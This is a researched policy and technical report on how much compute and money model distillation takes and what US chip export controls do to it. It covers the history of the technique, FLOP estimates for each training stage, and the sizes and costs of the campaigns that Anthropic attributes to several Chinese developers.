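# How much compute model distillation needs, and what chip export controls do to it

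## What distillation is and how its compute is counted

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Engineers have used it for two decades, mostly to make small, cheap versions of their own company's large models. It became a trade policy issue when US companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of running organised campaigns to collect a closed model's answers without authorisation, using large numbers of false accounts.

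The accusation also bears on US chip export controls, which may matter less if a company can learn from a rival's model through a paid interface. The controls require sellers to get a licence from the Commerce Department before shipping certain advanced chips, or the equipment for making them, to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) summarises their stated aims as limiting China's access to advanced chips and the AI applications that depend on them, and preserving the US lead. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) says distillation could undercut these controls because Chinese developers can draw on abilities that their American rivals have already built. Anthropic also wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation undermines the controls, but argued that it strengthens the case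 for them, because collecting answers at scale itself requires advanced chips. How much chip controls can slow distillation depends on how many arithmetic operations each step of a campaign takes, and on whose chips perform them.

### Two senses of the word

According to the short history in *KDFP* (2026), Bucilua and colleagues introduced the technique in 2006 as a way of compressing a large model. They used the large model to produce synthetic data, then trained a smaller classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) on it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the technique its name and a narrower technical meaning in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They observed that a classifier gives every class a probability, and that the probabilities of the wrong classes carry information that the smaller model, or student, doesn't get from the correct labels alone. For example,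 a network will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student to reproduce the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. A network computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

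T, the temperature, is normally 1. A confident teacher then gives wrong classes probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Raising T increases these probabilities. If two classes have scores that differ by 10, the odds between them are about 22,000 to 1 when T is 1, and about 1.6 to 1 when T is 20. The teacher and student both use the high temperature during training, and the student returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

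On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

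Most people now use the word more loosely, to mean using a stronger model's outputs to teach a weaker one, as the newsletter Interconnects explained in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, keeps the text of the replies and trains the student to predict that text token by token (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word). The standard procedure adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer y more probable given the prompt x, by minimising −log q(y|x). Only the answer's tokens count towards the error. *SODA* (2026) traces this procedure to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that the word now also covers using a strong model as a judge to grade a weaker model's attempts.

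A distiller of a closed model normally has only the text the model produces. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and customers use the model through an API, a programming interface that returns written answers. Matching probabilities requires the scores behind each token. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that customers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 cannot see these scores.

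A developer that holds a model's weights gets much more information from it than an API customer does. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), picks each token from a vocabulary of 129,280, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). With the weights, a developer gets all 129,280 probabilities at every position in a text, while an API customer gets one token. The customer could estimate the larger probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly, but the model would have to generate a new answer each time, and a token with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in a million tries. Hinton and colleagues found that soft targets often let a student train on much less data than its teacher, so a distiller who has only text should expect to need more data than one who has the probabilities.

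### Ordinary practice and unauthorised use

Anthropic describes distillation as routine among leading developers, who use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of developers' technical reports, gives many examples. Google trained Gemma 3 with a larger in-house teacher. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each field and then merged the experts into one model by distillation. Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. In the newer method, known as on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher scores every token. Alibaba's Qwen3 team reported that this took about a tenth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning would have taken and gave better results. In this form, distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, so the developers that save compute are those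 that own the teacher or have downloaded it. A company that buys answers through an API cannot simply copy the method.

Companies also distil their competitors' models. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The dispute with the Chinese developers is over authorisation. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict the training of competing systems without permission, as AsiaOne reported. Anthropic also does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. Even so, breaking a provider's terms is very different from stealing its model. Sokhansanj finds copyright, patent and trade-secret law all a poor fit, since a distiller receives the kind of answer that any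 customer could get, and considers the false identities and the evasion of bans a better basis for a legal case.

### The stages of building a distilled model

A company that distils a closed model still has to build its own model, and the work has five stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Second, the company collects answers from the closed model, called the teacher. Third, in supervised fine-tuning, the base model is trained to imitate those answers. Fourth, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to how the attempts score. The fifth stage is serving, which means running the finished model for users, and it lasts as long as people use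 the model.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the compute used in each stage of the model's training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens came first and took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the model to handle longer texts then took 119,000, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning took 5,000 in total. DeepSeek's own R1 models served as the teacher for reasoning. The 5,000 figure is a poor guide to later models, because the best of them now need large-scale reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects.

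### Counting operations

Compute for all these stages is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the two rules of thumb that analysts still use. A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The first rule is therefore that running a model with N parameters over D tokens takes about 2 × N × D FLOP.

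Training begins with the same forward pass, then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward one, because every layer needs two calculations, one for its own parameters and one for the signal passed back to the previous layer. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token and the backward pass about four, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, published by PPC Land, reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models that fits this rule, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

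| Stage | Model at work | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Student | 6 × N × D |
| Collecting answers | Teacher | 2 × N × D, with the teacher's N |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Student | 6 × N × D |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | 2 × N × D to write the attempts, and up to 6 × N × D to train on them |
| Serving | Student | 2 × N × D |

N in both rules stands for the active parameters, the ones that take part in processing any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for each token, because most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks, or experts, and a small gate that sends each token to only a few of them. All the parameters still have to be held in memory. At 16 bits each, they fill about 1,250 gigabytes, far more than one chip holds, so even a job with few operations needs a group of well-connected chips.

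Both rules leave out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. That part grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts ran to 1,024 tokens. By their formula, it would add about 12% at 10,000 tokens and 29% at 25,000 in a network with the standard shape and DeepSeek-V3's width. DeepSeek-V3's attention has a different design and may add more. Errors of that size matter when budgeting compute, but much less when comparing stages that differ a hundredfold.

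### The worked example

Suppose a developer collects 100 billion tokens from a closed teacher and uses them once to train a student with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3. That many tokens is realistic, since Interconnects estimated that the two largest campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026 totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange (one request and its reply). The fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open model, held 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects considered ten times that amount very reasonable.

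A student the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total parameters, is no longer large by Chinese standards. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, builds on a model with 750 billion total parameters, and the company designed its next flagship with roughly 3 trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Compute rises in proportion to active parameters, so a student with three times as many active parameters would need three times the operations for the same number of tokens.

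Fine-tuning the student in the example takes 6 × 37 billion × 100 billion, or 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. Generating 100 billion tokens with the student would take a third as much, 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining it on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 148 times as much as fine-tuning.

### From operations to GPU-hours and dollars

Manufacturers state a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Training jobs fall well short of it, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money in a way that comes down to two lines:

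GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

Cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For Nvidia's H800, the chip that DeepSeek used, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a utilisation of 15 to 35% in pretraining and fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation, one chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The worked example's 2.2 × 10²² operations would then take one chip 90 million seconds, or about 25,000 GPU-hours, which cost $50,000 at $2 an hour. The estimates range from 17,800 GPU-hours and $27,000 under the most favourable of these assumptions to 41,600 GPU-hours and $125,000 under the least favourable.

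According to its own records, DeepSeek needed 180,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens of pretraining. At that rate, 100 billion tokens would take 18,000 GPU-hours, which is close to the favourable end of the estimate above. Its cluster of 2,048 chips would finish in under nine hours. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster than the 16-bit numbers assumed in the peak figure above, so a developer that trains in 16 bits can expect to need more hours.

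Hourly prices also differ between chips. Nvidia's newer B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to an index cited by The Business Times, but it also does more work per hour. The $50,000 covers a single run that succeeds at the first attempt. DeepSeek's total for V3, $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour, likewise excludes earlier research and trial runs. The $50,000 also excludes the teacher's answers, which the developer has to buy and the teacher's chips have to compute.

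## Querying the teacher: tokens, money and whose chips do the work

Providers measure the size of distillation campaigns in exchanges, but compute and cost both depend on tokens. Nearly all the public counts come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Converting its counts into tokens requires assuming how long an exchange is, and defensible assumptions differ by a factor of almost 300.

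### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also accused Alibaba, the technology group behind the Qwen models, in a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Anthropic put Alibaba's campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in that letter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a much higher count for Alibaba and new counts for four other companies.

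| Published | Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not stated | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not stated | – |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated | – |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
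| September 2026 | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The June figure for Alibaba averages about 7 exchanges a second over 45 days. The September figure averages 19 a second, and about 35 on the busiest day, which had nearly 3 million exchanges. The two counts overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so they cannot be added. If the letter's count was complete, Alibaba's traffic must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. But Anthropic may have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

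Excluding the June letter, the February and September counts add up to about 206 million exchanges, almost three-quarters of them Alibaba's. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the US think tank SCSP, gives a lower total of 44.8 million, but it leaves out the September figures.

Other US companies have published much less. TechInformed reported that Google had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models. It also reported that OpenAI told a House committee, in a memo of 12 February 2026, that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on the work of US developers, but it gave no volume for that activity.

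In a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal law enforcement agencies) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development. The advisory's summary gives no count for any one company.

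### How the accusers attributed the traffic, and the replies

In February, Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

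A provider can use its own logs to count the requests from a set of accounts. Identifying who was behind each account is harder, because several companies may use the same ones. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Xiaomi had also sent requests through some of the accounts Alibaba used. SCSP therefore treats the request counts for each company as the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

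The advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies said that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the stated period would still be too early.

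Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it supports chip export controls. TechInformed reported that Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested Anthropic may have published in February partly to build a case against Chinese companies getting more chips. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, said the line between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry. Both comments are about how Anthropic presented the campaigns, and neither is a reason to think it miscounted.

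DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed published its article, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to The Standard's questions about the June letter. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US announcements groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as common practice and said some US companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. The foreign ministry rejected Anthropic's September report as a distortion of the facts and a smear, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. In these accounts, neither ministry disputed any specific number.

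### From exchanges to tokens

The estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot comes from Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates about 100 billion for MiniMax alone. It multiplies "at least 10 million" exchanges by 10,000 tokens; Anthropic's figure of 13 million exchanges would give 130 billion. Epoch AI took the 10,000 from Lambert, so the two estimates agree partly because they share an assumption.

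*State of AI* (2026) studied ordinary use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. It found that the average request and reply together came to about 5,400 tokens in late 2025, up from under 2,000 two years earlier. Prompts about programming were three to four times as long as general ones.

Coding agents use far more tokens. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as opening a file, changing it and running a test. Each step is a separate request that contains the whole session so far, including the instructions, the files and the results of earlier steps. *TraceLab* (2026) records real sessions with two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to *TokTier* (2026), it covers 43 developers and 357,161 steps. The average step had about 154,000 tokens of input and only 520 of output. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*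 (2026) reports an even longer average input, about 480,000 tokens per request, at one company that used Claude Code.

Most of this input is text the model has already processed. The provider keeps the intermediate results in a cache and reuses them at the next step. In TraceLab's sessions, 96% of the input came from the cache, which left about 6,600 new tokens per step. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found a similar pattern in another set of coding sessions, where cached text made up 94.75% of all tokens and output 0.36%. The number of cached tokens per turn also grew, from 70,000 at the start of a long session to 372,000 at the end.

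A total that includes cached tokens therefore counts the same text many times. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of how well agents program video games, Claude Opus 5 took 52.5 turns per task on average and used 5.1 million cached tokens, 280,000 new input tokens and 74,000 output tokens, or almost 5.5 million in all. A saved session would contain at most 354,000 tokens of distinct text, including the 74,000 that Claude wrote.

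Anthropic said that MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba all targeted agentic work or coding, so many of their exchanges may have looked like these steps. The table applies several possible exchange lengths to MiniMax's campaign, which Lambert and Epoch AI both estimated, and to Alibaba's, the largest on record.

| What is counted | Tokens per exchange | MiniMax (13 million exchanges) | Alibaba (151 million exchanges) |
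|---|---|---|---|
| Coding step, output only | 520 | 7 billion | 79 billion |
| Average OpenRouter request and reply | 5,400 | 70 billion | 820 billion |
| Coding step, new input and output | 7,100 | 92 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Lambert's lower assumption | 10,000 | 130 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Lambert's upper assumption | 25,000 | 325 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| Coding step, cached input included | 154,000 | 2 trillion | 23 trillion |

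The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens" is too vague to narrow this range. Which row to use depends on the purpose. New input and output together largely determine the teacher's compute, while output alone measures how much the teacher wrote. The worked example's 100 billion tokens is close to the total for MiniMax's campaign when counting new input and output. In ordinary coding sessions, however, most of those tokens would be files and test results, and Claude would have written about 7% of them.

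Replies with written-out reasoning are much longer than a typical coding step. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones using 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. If Claude's replies to MiniMax and Alibaba had also averaged 5,000 tokens, it would have written 65 billion tokens for MiniMax and 755 billion for Alibaba.

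Exchange counts are also an imperfect measure of how many training examples a company obtains. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Z.ai in ten days of June, and said most of them cleaned up text Z.ai had already collected. Other companies had Claude grade answers, which may take only a few tokens of output. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which would not appear in a count of its own requests.

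### The teacher's compute

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the number of active parameters in their leading closed models, so the teacher sizes below are assumptions. By the 2 × N × D rule, a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need 2 × 10²² FLOP to produce the worked example's 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the student on those tokens takes almost the same amount, 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. A teacher with a trillion active parameters would need 2 × 10²³ FLOP to produce them.

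The provider's chips do all of this work. The distiller only has to send text and store the replies. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 billion tokens take up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Collecting coding sessions takes somewhat more equipment, because the agent's tools run on the customer's side. The agents in TraceLab made 432,510 tool calls, more than one per step. But opening files and running tests mostly uses ordinary processors and needs few AI chips.

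In long coding sessions, the rule applies only to new tokens, since the provider has already processed the cached ones. Treating all 154,000 tokens of an average step as new would overstate this part of the compute by a factor of about 22. Cached tokens still add to the compute for attention. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a context of 154,000 tokens would nearly triple the operations per new token in a network of DeepSeek-V3's width. Many recent models use forms of attention that need less compute, so the real increase may be smaller.

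The number of chips needed also depends on how efficiently they run. A model can read the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory while it writes. At 25% utilisation, the middle of the range used earlier for training, the smaller teacher would need about 22,500 H800 GPU-hours for 100 billion tokens. At 5%, an illustrative figure for slow generation, it would need about 112,000. The trillion-parameter teacher would need ten times as many GPU-hours in each case.

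Alibaba's campaign was much larger than the worked example. At 10,000 new tokens per exchange, its 151 million exchanges come to 1.5 trillion tokens. Generating them would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP with the smaller teacher and 3 × 10²⁴ with the larger one. The second figure is close to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to pretrain the worked example's student from scratch. Spread over the 92 days from May to July, the work would have occupied about 150 H800s with the smaller teacher or 1,500 with the larger one at 25% utilisation, and five times as many at 5%. If Claude Opus needs roughly as much compute per token as the larger teacher, Anthropic unknowingly did about as much computation for Alibaba as it takes to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

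In Interconnects, Lambert called distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone. Generating training text can take a lot of compute. Lambert and his colleagues used millions of GPU-hours on a US government supercomputer, along with cloud credits, to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3. A company that buys its text through an API leaves that computation to the seller.

Some companies may also have saved compute on serving customers. Anthropic said that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. Moonshot also kept at least some of the answers for training. For each of these requests, Anthropic's chips did the computing that Moonshot's would otherwise have done.

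This weakens Anthropic's argument that collecting answers at scale requires advanced chips. The querying does require them, but they are the provider's chips, which the distiller reaches over the internet. The distiller needs advanced chips of its own once it starts training on the answers.

### What the answers cost

According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), providers charge the most for output tokens, less for new input and the least for cached input. Output is the most expensive because the model has to generate it one token at a time. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives the rates for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that Anthropic said Alibaba targeted. A million tokens cost $5 as new input, $6.25 as input written to the cache, $0.50 as cached input and $25 as output.

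In June 2026, output cost $25 per million tokens from Opus 4.8, $30 from GPT-5.5, $15 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $5 from Claude Haiku 4.5, according to CGTN (2026). If the teacher wrote all 100 billion tokens of the worked example, they would cost $2.5 million from Opus, $3 million from GPT-5.5, $1.5 million from Sonnet or $500,000 from Haiku. Prompts would add to the cost, but only a little if they were short.

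In coding sessions, input makes up most of the bill. *TraceLab* puts the average step at $0.11 at list prices, of which 59.5% pays for re-reading cached text, 29.2% for new input and only 11.2% for output. The model writes 520 tokens per step, so each million tokens of output costs about $210, including the cost of input. At that rate, 100 billion tokens of Claude's output would cost around $21 million, or about $1.6 million if the 100 billion also included new input. Costs would be far higher without the discount for cached text, which cut the Claude bill by 88.6% at the company studied in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*.

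A reply with 5,000 tokens of reasoning costs 12.5 cents at the Opus rate, slightly more than the 11 cents for an average coding step. At these prices, the February campaigns would have cost DeepSeek about $17,000 to $19,000 and MiniMax about $1.4 to $1.6 million. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost $17 to $19 million, or $94 million if each had produced 25,000 tokens of output.

Distillers probably paid less than list price. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A subscription has a flat monthly fee, so the saving depends on how heavily each account is used. Suppose the fee is $200 a month with no usage limit. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. At 11 cents each, a month at that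 rate would be worth about $2,800 per account, 14 times the fee. The cost per exchange would fall to less than one cent, and the same discount would bring the cost of 100 billion output tokens to around $180,000.

Such a plan would not have saved money for the campaign in the June letter. Its 25,000 accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, which would have cost $127 per account at list price, less than one month's fee. Usage limits and account closures also reduce what a subscription is worth to a distiller. Many companies get access through resellers, and Anthropic says some resellers use stolen payment cards and credentials. The price distillers pay is therefore unknown.

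Even with a large discount, the answers cost more than the compute for fine-tuning. The list price of $2.5 million is 50 times the $50,000 estimated earlier for fine-tuning the student. At $2 an hour, the same money would pay for 1.25 million H800 GPU-hours, almost half of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. If the developer instead generated 100 billion tokens with an open-weight model that has 37 billion active parameters, it would need about 8,300 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation or 42,000 at 5%, which would cost between $17,000 and $83,000. Opus's answers are 30 to 150 times as expensive at list price, and a developer would buy them because its own models cannot yet produce answers like them.

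A company short of chips may find the higher price acceptable. Renting a large cluster requires a big upfront financial commitment, while an API charges only for what the customer uses. Lambert argued that for developers who have the money for more research chips but can't get them because supply is limited, closed models are one of the few other ways to get more compute. He also thought it far easier to get access to a "banned" API than to smuggle tens of thousands of GPUs into the country and set them up.

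## Training the student on the collected answers

Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage in a campaign where the developer must obtain its own chips. The earlier estimate of 25,000 H800 GPU-hours for the worked example, less than 1% of what pretraining takes, assumes a single pass over the data, a cluster with enough memory, and a finished base model.

### From answers to training examples

The developer first decides which answers to keep. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes how the company built the set of examples it later used to train smaller models. An intermediate version of R1 answered each reasoning prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. It checked some answers with simple programs and used its DeepSeek-V3 model to compare others with a reference solution. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained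 long paragraphs. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other subjects.

DeepSeek used 5,000 H800 GPU-hours to create the fine-tuning data. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens it kept would have taken about 1,800 GPU-hours if the GPUs ran at 5% utilisation, so DeepSeek probably used much of the rest to generate answers it rejected and to grade answers. A company that buys answers through an API also has to pay for the ones it rejects.

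Filtering may not be worthwhile. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a set of reasoning examples. In one, the researchers had R1 write 63,200 answers to maths questions, used different filters to select half of them, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on each selection. Students averaged 41.6 points over eight tests when trained on a random half, 40.0 when trained on a half verified by a GPT model, and 41.9 when trained on all the answers. The researchers decided to keep every answer.

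The questions made a bigger difference. Average scores differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions. Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part.

Next, a program formats the data by converting each prompt and answer into tokens and inserting markers that show where the user's turn ends and where the reasoning starts and stops. Guha and colleagues compared two styles of reasoning marker and got roughly equal scores. They also packed short examples together into longer sequences to save compute, which did not clearly harm the results.

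The student then learns to predict each answer token by token. After each batch of examples, an algorithm called the optimiser updates the student's weights. DeepSeek used batches of 64 examples for its smaller models. Prompt tokens don't count towards the error, but the student still has to process them, so each one takes almost as much compute as an answer token.

Because the teacher has already written the answers, the student doesn't have to generate text token by token during training, a slow step that reinforcement learning requires. The drawback is that the student is trained only to continue the teacher's text, whereas in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes.

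### Compute for one pass and for several

Developers usually train the student on the data more than once. DeepSeek made two to three passes when it distilled R1 into smaller models. Guha and colleagues made five passes over their larger sets and 13 over sets of fewer than 1,000 examples, because fewer passes over those small sets would have given the student too few updates. The table shows the worked example with different numbers of passes, at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

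| Passes over 100 billion tokens | FLOP | H800 GPU-hours | Cost | Share of pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 × 10²² | 25,000 | $50,000 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.7 × 10²² | 75,000 | $150,000 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 125,000 | $250,000 | 3.4% |

Even five passes over 100 billion tokens take less than 4% of the compute for pretraining, and 100 billion tokens is a lot for this stage. It would make almost 19 million examples at DeepSeek's average of 5,355 tokens each, while Lambert puts fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts. A million examples of DeepSeek's average length would take the student in the worked example about 1,300 GPU-hours per pass.

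Training on coding sessions can take far more compute if the developer saves every step as a separate example, because each step repeats the whole session so far. At the average lengths in the TraceLab recordings, 100 billion new tokens would grow to about 2.2 trillion, and one pass would take around 540,000 GPU-hours, or 15% of the operations in pretraining.

Saving each session once, as a single long sequence, avoids the repetition. But many of these sequences would be much longer than the 32,768 tokens that DeepSeek allowed in its distillation runs, and the extra length would add to the compute for attention.

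### The memory floor

Fine-tuning a large model takes few operations compared with pretraining, but it needs just as much memory for the model itself. The chips have to hold the weights, a gradient for each weight (the size and direction of its effect on the error) and two running averages that the optimiser builds from past gradients. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek stored the weights and gradients as 32-bit numbers and the two averages as 16-bit numbers. That comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or about 7,500 gigabytes for 671 billion parameters, which is six times as much as 16-bit weights alone would need.

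An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model and its optimiser state takes 94 of them, or 125 if the averages are also 32-bit numbers. Training also needs memory for a low-precision copy of the weights, which the chips use for most of the arithmetic, and for the intermediate results that the backward pass uses, so a real run would need well over 100 chips. A cluster of 256, an eighth of the size of the one on which DeepSeek trained V3, could finish one pass of the worked example in about four days.

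Developers can use fewer chips than this minimum. DeepSeek kept an additional running average of the weights in ordinary server memory, and a developer could move other parts of the training state there too, although this would usually slow training. A developer could also freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones. Frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, and the 16-bit weights alone fit on 16 chips, but the student may learn less than if all its weights were trained.

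Models with fewer total parameters need far less hardware at minimum. A 32-billion-parameter student that uses all its parameters for every token needs nearly as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3, but its weights, gradients and averages take up only about 360 gigabytes, which fits in one server with eight H800s. University groups can train smaller students like this, and most of the public evidence comes from them.

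### Why reasoning traces made imitation more useful

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) gave good reason at the time to doubt that a student could learn much from a closed model's answers. It examined whether open models, such as the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. The students learned to copy ChatGPT's style and follow instructions so well that human raters had trouble telling them from the original, but they fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The researchers concluded that companies could protect their lead by pretraining powerful base models.

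Chatbot answers from that period included little of the work behind them. A student trained only on the final answer to a hard maths problem may not learn how to reach similar answers itself. Reasoning models write out their attempts, checks and corrections, often over thousands of tokens. Each step is much easier to predict than the final answer would be on its own, and the student learns to write out similar steps for new problems.

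Guha and colleagues measured how much this written reasoning can improve a model's answers. They gave problems from the 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, to an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model that lets users turn reasoning on or off. The model solved 45.3% of the problems with reasoning on and 2.0% with it off. The difference was much smaller on programming problems (68.4% and 67.1%), perhaps because the model often began to reason even when told not to.

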